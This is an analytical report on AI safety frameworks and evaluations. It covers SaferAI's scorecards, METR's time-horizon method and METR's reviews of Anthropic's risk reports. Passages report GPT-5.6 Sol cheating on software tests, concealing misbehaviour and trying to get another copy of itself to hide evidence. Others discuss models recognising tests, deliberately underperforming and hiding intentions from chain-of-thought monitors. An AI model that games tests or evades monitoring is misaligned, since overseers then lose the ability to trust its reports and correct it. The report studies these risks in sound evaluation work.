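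The Future of Life Institute (2025) provides one rough outside check on SaferAI's grades. In July 2025 it released risk identification scores for five companies, based on criteria and weights nearly identical to SaferAI's. Meta scored 33% in that release and 23% in SaferAI's paper, OpenAI 27% and 32%, and Anthropic 28% and 26%. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks between the two assessments, so their scores can't be compared. The raters for the institute's release may have read more than the frameworks, which would explain part of the differences. Still, Meta's two scores differ by ten points, as much as first and third place in SaferAI's overall table, so a gap of one or two points, like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, means very little.

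SaferAI published its weights and its score on every criterion, so anyone can recalculate the totals. Most are correct, but there are errors in the row for key risk indicators. Meta's component scores there give a total of 25%, but the table lists 33%, and the totals for several other companies are also wrong. These errors change no company's overall score by more than about half a point.

### G42's grade

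G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses in footnotes, and again above its profile of G42, that it "contributed to the process of writing" G42's framework. It doesn't specify there what it advised, or whether the people who scored G42 had worked on the framework.

G42 owes its rank to its governance score. On the other three dimensions alone, it would fall to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. It got 90% each for its annual external audits and its governance board, which is the only dedicated risk committee of managers in any of the twelve frameworks. G42 said it had used advice from METR and SaferAI on governance and one other subject, so SaferAI may have suggested some of the features it later rewarded. However, a grader with no ties to G42 would also have had to reward those features under the same criteria.

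One of the strengths SaferAI lists for G42 is that the company named outside collaborators who helped refine its choice of risks. The collaborators G42 credits are METR and SaferAI, so SaferAI seems, awkwardly, to have counted its own involvement in G42's favour. It was not lenient elsewhere, giving G42 2% for its measures against loss of control and 25% for sharing test results, and criticising its risk tolerance as imprecise.

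### Three rounds of ratings

SaferAI changed its method after the first round, which makes its ratings hard to compare over time.

| | October 2024 | July 2025 | Latest paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What SaferAI read | All public documents | Safety frameworks | Safety frameworks |
| Scale | 0 to 5 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Anthropic | 2.2 ("moderate") | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
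| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | "very weak" | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 0 ("very weak") | 18% | 16% |

In 2024 SaferAI graded companies on how they tested their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risks. xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing on the subject, Siméon Campos said in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. A sixth company, Mistral, was rated "very weak". It later dropped out of the ratings because it never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. SaferAI noted in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that no company came near the 4 out of 5 it required for "strong" risk management.

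Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that by July 2025 SaferAI was using the 65 criteria and reading only the frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than before, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. SaferAI attributes this partly to changes in the text of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

Anthropic had loosened its policy's security requirements against insiders, people with authorised access who help steal a model, one week before it released a model that needed this level of protection. Since its first policy in 2023, it had also cut its plans for a pause and the numerical safety margin meant to trigger tests early. Google DeepMind had made its safeguards depend on other companies adopting them too. It had also removed a target date for implementing its framework and replaced a fixed testing schedule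 with a promise of "regular" tests.

These changes can explain only part of the fall. Full marks on the four criteria they affect most directly (halting development, handling incidents, and two on the security of model weights) would have added about four points to Anthropic's total under the current weighting. Its 2024 score of 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, was nine points higher than its July 2025 score, though the two scales may not line up exactly, so this gap is only a rough guide. For Google DeepMind, full marks for a fixed testing schedule would have added about one point.

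The change of method probably explains much of the rest. Once SaferAI stopped reading research papers and model documentation, companies that publish a lot of both could lose more points. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described how it searched its models for unexpected dangers. Its framework doesn't promise to keep doing this, so Anthropic now gets 0 on an item worth five points of the total. SaferAI made the change because a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned, and because large companies publish far more than small ones. Measuring how much of the fall came from weaker policies would require grading the 2024 texts by the 2025 method, and SaferAI has not published such a comparison.

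The July 2025 and latest scores are easier to compare, since SaferAI kept the criteria fixed. In August 2025 xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework, and its score fell by two points. In September Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework that replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed the twofold speed-up figure from its threshold for AI research. SaferAI marked it down on several criteria for these changes, but its total stayed at 20%, so it must have gained on other criteria or lost too little to show in the total.

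### What a grade measures

These scores are based on what companies wrote. SaferAI acknowledges that they may therefore underrate a careful company that publishes little or overrate a careless one that promises a lot. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on its testing.

The criteria also reward the presence of a commitment more than its quality. A company can earn marks for a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for an outside audit by people who lack the necessary skill. Amazon's 90% for describing its security measures, the highest score of the twelve, reflects details such as the encryption standards it uses. Those details are informative, but SaferAI could not check whether a thief could still steal the models.

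With 65 criteria, even a major change to a framework can have little effect on the total score. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, one of the central ideas of the 2023 proposal. SaferAI graded an earlier version, from May 2025, and gave this part of the policy 50%. If that part had scored 0, Anthropic's total would have fallen by about 1.6 points, roughly what a company would lose by dropping an incident-handling procedure that had earned full marks. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether a company would stop building a dangerous model, and the score on the individual criterion is a better one.

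Anthropic's 34% score is also out of date because the company has since revised its policy several times. SaferAI credits Anthropic for explaining the February change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own changes.

Each score comes with quotations from the framework, the rater's reasoning and suggestions for improvement, but no reply from the company. Outsiders therefore can't tell which criticisms a company accepts, or where it believes its unpublished practice is better than what its framework describes.

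### Other scorecards

SaferAI's approach has advantages and drawbacks compared with two other schemes. One is *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The other is the Future of Life Institute's index.

| | SaferAI | GovAI's rubric | Future of Life Institute's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Published frameworks | Published frameworks | Company safety in general |
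| Criteria | 65 | 7 | 35 in December 2025 |
| Scale | 0 to 100% | A to F | Letter grades |
| Graders | SaferAI's researchers | None yet; the authors only proposed it | A panel of AI experts |

GovAI's criteria are broad qualities such as robustness. An expert could use them to fail a framework that covers every expected topic but would not work. SaferAI's checklist can miss that kind of failure. SaferAI objects that a criterion like "robustness" doesn't tell a company what to change. SaferAI's own criteria tell companies what to change and leave less to each grader's judgment. But there is no set of grades from GovAI's rubric to compare with SaferAI's.

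The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), from the same month as SaferAI's second round, graded companies and ranked them in a different order from SaferAI. Anthropic and OpenAI again took the first two places, but Google DeepMind came third, where SaferAI had put Meta, and Meta came behind xAI. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

SaferAI attributes such differences to scope, because the other scorecards also count safety research and documentation about individual models. But scope can't be the whole explanation. Four of the 35 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) dealt with safety frameworks alone, and on those Google DeepMind got a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI put it 13 points behind OpenAI. The two organisations evidently disagree about the frameworks themselves,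 perhaps because SaferAI deducts so many marks for words like "may".

Both do agree that the written frameworks are weak. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticized companies for lacking independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards, all of which are among SaferAI's main complaints. They added that the companies' practice fell short of even their published frameworks. But this is not fully independent support for SaferAI's findings, because the institute's criteria for risk identification had closely matched SaferAI's that summer.

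The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved closer to SaferAI's order by ranking Meta above xAI. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic still ranked first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

### Aviation and nuclear power as a yardstick

Every low score in SaferAI's table depends on the assumption that AI companies should meet the standards of much older industries. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and accepts that a young field will fall short of it.

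It argues for the benchmark partly on grounds of honesty, since a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down. If it hasn't, the decision is hidden in its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't dispute it. A written tolerance would also make it obvious when a company loosened its standards. Because some AI disasters might be irreversible, companies can't rely on learning from them afterwards.

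That last point also counts against the comparison. Older industries gradually improved their safety practices by studying accidents. AI developers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so a tolerance of "1% a year" could be a guess that looks like a measurement. Unlike aircraft makers, they also have to consider that a model might deliberately perform badly on a test to hide what it can do.

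Another objection, raised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. GovAI thinks considering this added risk often makes sense, but warns that companies may lower their safeguards because a competitor has done so. SaferAI marks companies down for such clauses, since each company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to follow. By 2026, some newer policies went further and made a company's response to danger depend on what its competitors did, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

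Holden Karnofsky made a related argument when he publicly explained Anthropic's February 2026 policy. He was not replying to SaferAI, but SaferAI cites his post for the view that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk, since a company that must halt at a certain finding has a reason not to make it.

These objections are much stronger against the numerical risk tolerances SaferAI asks for, which nobody yet knows how to calculate well, than against governance. A company doesn't need accident statistics to appoint a risk officer who isn't responsible for the product, or to let an auditor report to the board. Yet most of the twelve frameworks provide for neither, including those of large companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta that could easily afford both. Low marks for governance are therefore a fairer criticism of the companies than low marks for risk tolerance.

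## What do model tests tell a developer about its thresholds?

A capability threshold has no effect until someone decides that a model has crossed it. Most of the evidence for that decision comes from testing the model, and developers do most of the testing themselves. METR has also tested models since 2023, mainly for their ability to work autonomously. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on these tests. METR worked with OpenAI or Anthropic on twelve, and for the other three it tested Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families without the companies' involvement.

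### From access to a judgement

An evaluation depends on the access the developer grants, and in 2023 OpenAI granted too little for a firm conclusion about GPT-4. It gave METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, several early versions of the model. METR couldn't fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks) and never received the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. In its system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, OpenAI acknowledged that METR would have to test and fine-tune the released version to judge the risks reliably. METR later said there had been no formal expectation that the exercise would inform OpenAI's release decision.

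OpenAI provided much more for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR received the final version and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that OpenAI had removed its guardrails (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model as an agent and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier risk assessment.

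Once METR has access, it runs the model on a set of software tasks, using a program that lets the model issue commands and see the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 170 tasks. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the hardest, which takes a person about eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Each model attempts each task about eight times. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

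METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person, so it hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed over 800 attempts. A task's rating uses only the successful attempts, which were about half of the total on the longer tasks (286 of 558). For 21 tasks without human times, METR used its researchers' estimates.

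The researchers then read transcripts of the model's runs to find out why it failed. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1 did this in only two, but it gave up too early in 16. A model that gives up early may be capable of more than its score suggests, and it might succeed more often with better instructions. Transcripts can also reveal successes that the model didn't earn.

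In its final step, METR judges whether the model poses a particular danger, such as being able to automate AI research. A score contributes to this judgement but doesn't settle it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs, so a model may finish a "ten-hour" task in minutes.

Kwa and colleagues calculate the horizon with a logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

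p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, and t is the time the task takes a human, averaged over successful attempts. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures across all tasks. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

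Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. Each doubling of a task's length then lowers the number inside σ by 0.6:

| Time a human needs | Number inside σ | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.59 | 93% |
| 2 hours | 1.39 | 80% |
| 5 hours | 0.60 | 65% |
| 10 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 20 hours | −0.60 | 35% |
| 40 hours | −1.20 | 23% |

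To reach an 80% success rate, the number inside σ has to be about 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6, so this takes about 2.3 halvings, which makes the task about five times shorter. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of about two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

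The gap can be larger. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest on record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was almost eleven times shorter, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4. It was also no better than that of older models, so whether Opus 4.5 was a big advance depended on the figure used.

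The figure that matters for safety depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily try many times may need only an occasional success. A company that hands its research to AI agents needs them to be reliable, or an easy way to catch their mistakes.

The horizon also depends on which humans METR times. When METR had people fix problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. A task that METR rates at four hours might therefore take less than an hour for someone who knows the code. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's sample of people is too small and biased to justify how much readers rely on the results.

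Kwa and colleagues partly concede the point. They trust the trend across models more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together. That is a good defence of the trend, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months. It helps a developer less, because a developer has to know whether one model is above or below a fixed threshold. The AI research tier in METR's example framework, for instance, begins at a 50% horizon of eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Even if METR's tasks were exactly the kind the tier describes, this result couldn't show whether the model had reached the threshold.

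### What OpenAI had to confirm about GPT-5

Task results don't show how a company trained a model, and the training can change what the results mean. For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR therefore added an assurance checklist, on which OpenAI confirmed facts that METR could not observe.

If a company penalises a model during training for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought. An innocent-looking transcript would then be much weaker evidence that the model is harmless. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the company trained it this way.

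METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or through AI systems replicating themselves outside human control. This judgement covered models that didn't exist yet, so it depended on OpenAI continuing to build them in much the same way. In November 2025, METR applied the judgement to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no important changes in its architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to act on. METR could measure the time horizon itself, but an outsider depends largely on the developer for information about architecture and training.

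A checklist is only as reliable as the developer's answers, but it at least records specific claims that someone with access to the company's files could check later.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026 the time horizon had become unreliable. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer in one task, and in another it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

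The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The range is so wide because very few tasks set the top of the scale. Only five of the 228 are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

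None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for a different skill, finding flaws in a test. METR believes the wording of its instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, in which case part of the result comes from the test and not the model.

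METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This conclusion is plausible but much less independent than a measurement would have been. The trend is also weak evidence against a sudden jump in ability, which an outside test should be able to detect.

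### Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's threshold

METR tried to determine whether using Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, would dramatically speed up AI research at the company, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It addressed these two questions instead of producing a single number. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks.

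One of the five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had already used the contest to study a weakness of ordinary scores, which is that an AI agent may do well only because it spends a lot on computing. In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing people and agents at equal cost. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people are better value than agents. METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement in the contest costs $2,500 in human labour. Another task tested reasoning about conceptual arguments, which is also part of research but cannot be scored by time.

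METR wrote that it did not intend the evaluation to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had not assessed whether the model acts as its developers intend (alignment). Anthropic could edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites outside testing to support a decision about a threshold. Anthropic determined that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its researchers and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It said external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". This is weaker than confirmation, because a short test can produce consistent findings even if it could not have shown the determination to be wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also named METR as an external evaluator immediately before describing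 the model's strong results on Anthropic's own alignment test. A quick reader could assume that METR supported those results, which it had not examined.

Within weeks, METR had a different kind of evidence, from its 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

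This doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in September, because METR's range includes speeds below the threshold and METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI. But METR's second question about Opus 5.5 concerned the company's pace of work, and ten days with a model can reveal little about that.

### Who makes the decision

In each of these cases the developer decided whether its model had crossed a threshold. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company tests successive versions of a model before release and then determines its safety level. Anthropic wrote that the testing had "informed" its decision to release Opus 4.5 under its ASL-3 safeguards. Tests can also lead to changes before a release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR about a cycle of testing and fixes.

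The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out what developers want from outsiders. It describes three uses:

- Confirmation: outsiders check the developer's own work, by repeating a test, reviewing its design or examining whether the evidence supports the conclusion.
- Robustness: outsiders apply their own methods, or attack the safeguards, to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds.
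- Supplementation: outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for example in biology.

The forum gives METR as an example of the second use, and METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 fit. Using different methods can expose an error that the developer would repeat whenever it reran its own test, but it doesn't show whether the developer ran that test properly or drew the right conclusion from it. Anthropic's reference to "consistent" findings obscures this distinction, because METR's capability tests did not check Anthropic's own measurements.

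According to the forum, outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes. The developer judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and decides when to bring in outside evaluators and how deeply they should look. The forum suggests limited confirmation for models far from a threshold and broader testing for those close to it. That is a sensible use of scarce experts, but the developer's own tests determine how close a model seems to be, so a developer that underestimates its model may also ask for too little outside testing.

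### From a score to "safe to release"

A low score can be good evidence that a model is below a threshold. If a model can't complete a well-defined task, it will probably also fail the messier version that a real attack or research project involves. This reasoning was fairly strong when models failed most of METR's long tasks. It works only if the test contains enough tasks that the model can't do.

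METR is running out of tasks hard enough to show where models' abilities end. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left little evidence of its limits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then scored "at least 16 hours", the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Harder tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend several days on each one to establish how long it takes. METR's latest assessment is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The test therefore becomes less precise as models approach the thresholds it is supposed to help judge.

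High scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, they rarely involve other people or agents, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. A long horizon can therefore overstate what a model would achieve in a real workplace. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His criticism applies more strongly to such forecasts than to a finding that a model fails even the tidy tasks.

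Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. The problem is even bigger when a model can recognise a test, because it could then behave unusually well or deliberately perform badly to appear less capable. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe no one is watching.

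METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI noticed and reported incidents from its own use of the model. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would be more worried that they had learned to hide their misbehaviour.

This is a reasonable argument about OpenAI's monitoring, but it implies that the tests are less useful. A model that behaves well could be safer or better at avoiding detection, and a behavioural test may not distinguish the two. In OpenAI's incidents, the model also made attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence, so not all of the misconduct was as open as the cheating. Mallen was more confident about current models, telling NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that they don't game tasks for long-term goals.

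Even a perfect test just before release could come too late. In January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing them just before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk. A company's staff may use a model for months before customers do, and thieves could steal it during that time. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, it begins when the company's researchers start using the model. Rodriguez reported that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had three internal models better than anything it had released. Checking what OpenAI offered to the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began inside OpenAI.

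Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. By then, the developer has finished most of the work. A bad result can still lead it to delay the release or add safeguards, but comes too late to affect months of internal use. METR now proposes to study what happens inside the companies, including any incidents, whether their agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

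## What do evaluators find when they review a company's risk evidence?

A developer's case that its models are safe enough depends on test scores, how the company trained the models, how its staff use them and whether its monitoring would catch misbehaviour. Anthropic sets out this case in its risk reports, and METR published five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026. In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It objected mainly to the evidence. In May it thought Anthropic had not shown what it claimed, and in November it thought the public text understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

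### How Anthropic argues that a risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers: misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment, and four of them carry much of the argument:

- Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
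- The misalignment it already knows about is likely to do little harm.
- Its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed.
- If they did, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Because Anthropic is so tentative about whether it could contain hidden misalignment, a lot depends on its claim that there is none. It bases that claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

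A reviewer has to ask whether these four checks are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each would miss a hidden problem one time in five. If they fail independently, all four miss it about once in 625 cases. If they all fail for the same reason, such as models recognising when Anthropic is testing them, all four miss it one time in five. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

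Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. A review like this can find a missing step or an unsupported claim, but establishing whether Anthropic's monitoring catches as much as the company believes would take the underlying data or a test of the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and METR says the company's feedback did not change the review's conclusions.

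METR reviewed the section on automated research separately. It has not published a review of the section on chemical and biological weapons, a field it has never specialised in.

Outside review of these reports started as an experiment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the first one as practice for duties that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. The current policy makes risk reports subject to external review, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic itself invited METR to review the section on automated research.

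Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons since its previous report, so readers can't simply compare the verdicts in the two reports.

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It applied the same assessment to future models within certain limits.

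Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had never had so much access for an evaluation, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Having both kinds of draft lets a reviewer check whether the public text gives a fair picture of the private one, and a year later METR found that it did not.

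Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This time METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, says the evidence was generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

METR published a review of each version and said it would publish another if changes in Anthropic's final text affected METR's opinions. Without the earlier review, readers would have seen only METR's opinion of the revised argument.

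### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. A model able to do research by itself could advance a field faster than people can manage the consequences. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

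Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results.

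METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up AI research well before that point. A survey in which every employee said the model couldn't replace a researcher would not rule out such a speedup.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what had emerged since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

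That is reasonable evidence about a model that many people had been using for months. But most of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it can't show that the company had good grounds for its conclusion at the time. A developer that relies on evidence gathered after release could be right about one model and wrong about the next.

METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic planned to amend its report, so METR wrote a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to cover the expected changes. In it, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR advised readers to use the original review, which covered the report as METR first received it.

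### Was Anthropic's progress twice as fast?

By autumn, the main question was the one METR had raised in May about acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would be met if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubled, so that two years' worth happened in one.

Zinner describes the conditions attached to the second route. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can therefore measure a doubling and still conclude that it has not met the threshold.

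In its August report, which covered the models it had on 15 July, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR investigated from mid-August to late October and published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then.

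METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that number, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.2. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

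This disagreement is narrow, because nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the other conditions in the policy call for judgement. METR's more serious finding was that the public couldn't tell from Anthropic's wording how close the company was to the threshold.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), goes beyond the July models and assesses how fast the company's AI R&D was progressing by the autumn. METR's evidence included test scores for unreleased models and data on Anthropic's training efficiency, staff numbers, computing power, the amount of code its staff produced and its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, as thezvi noted, but two of its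 specialists on measuring the acceleration met METR frequently.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at its earlier pace. The interval includes values on both sides of 2, so the index alone isn't enough to tell whether the pace had doubled.

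METR then had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The acceleration also seemed to begin around the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up their work by assisting them, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

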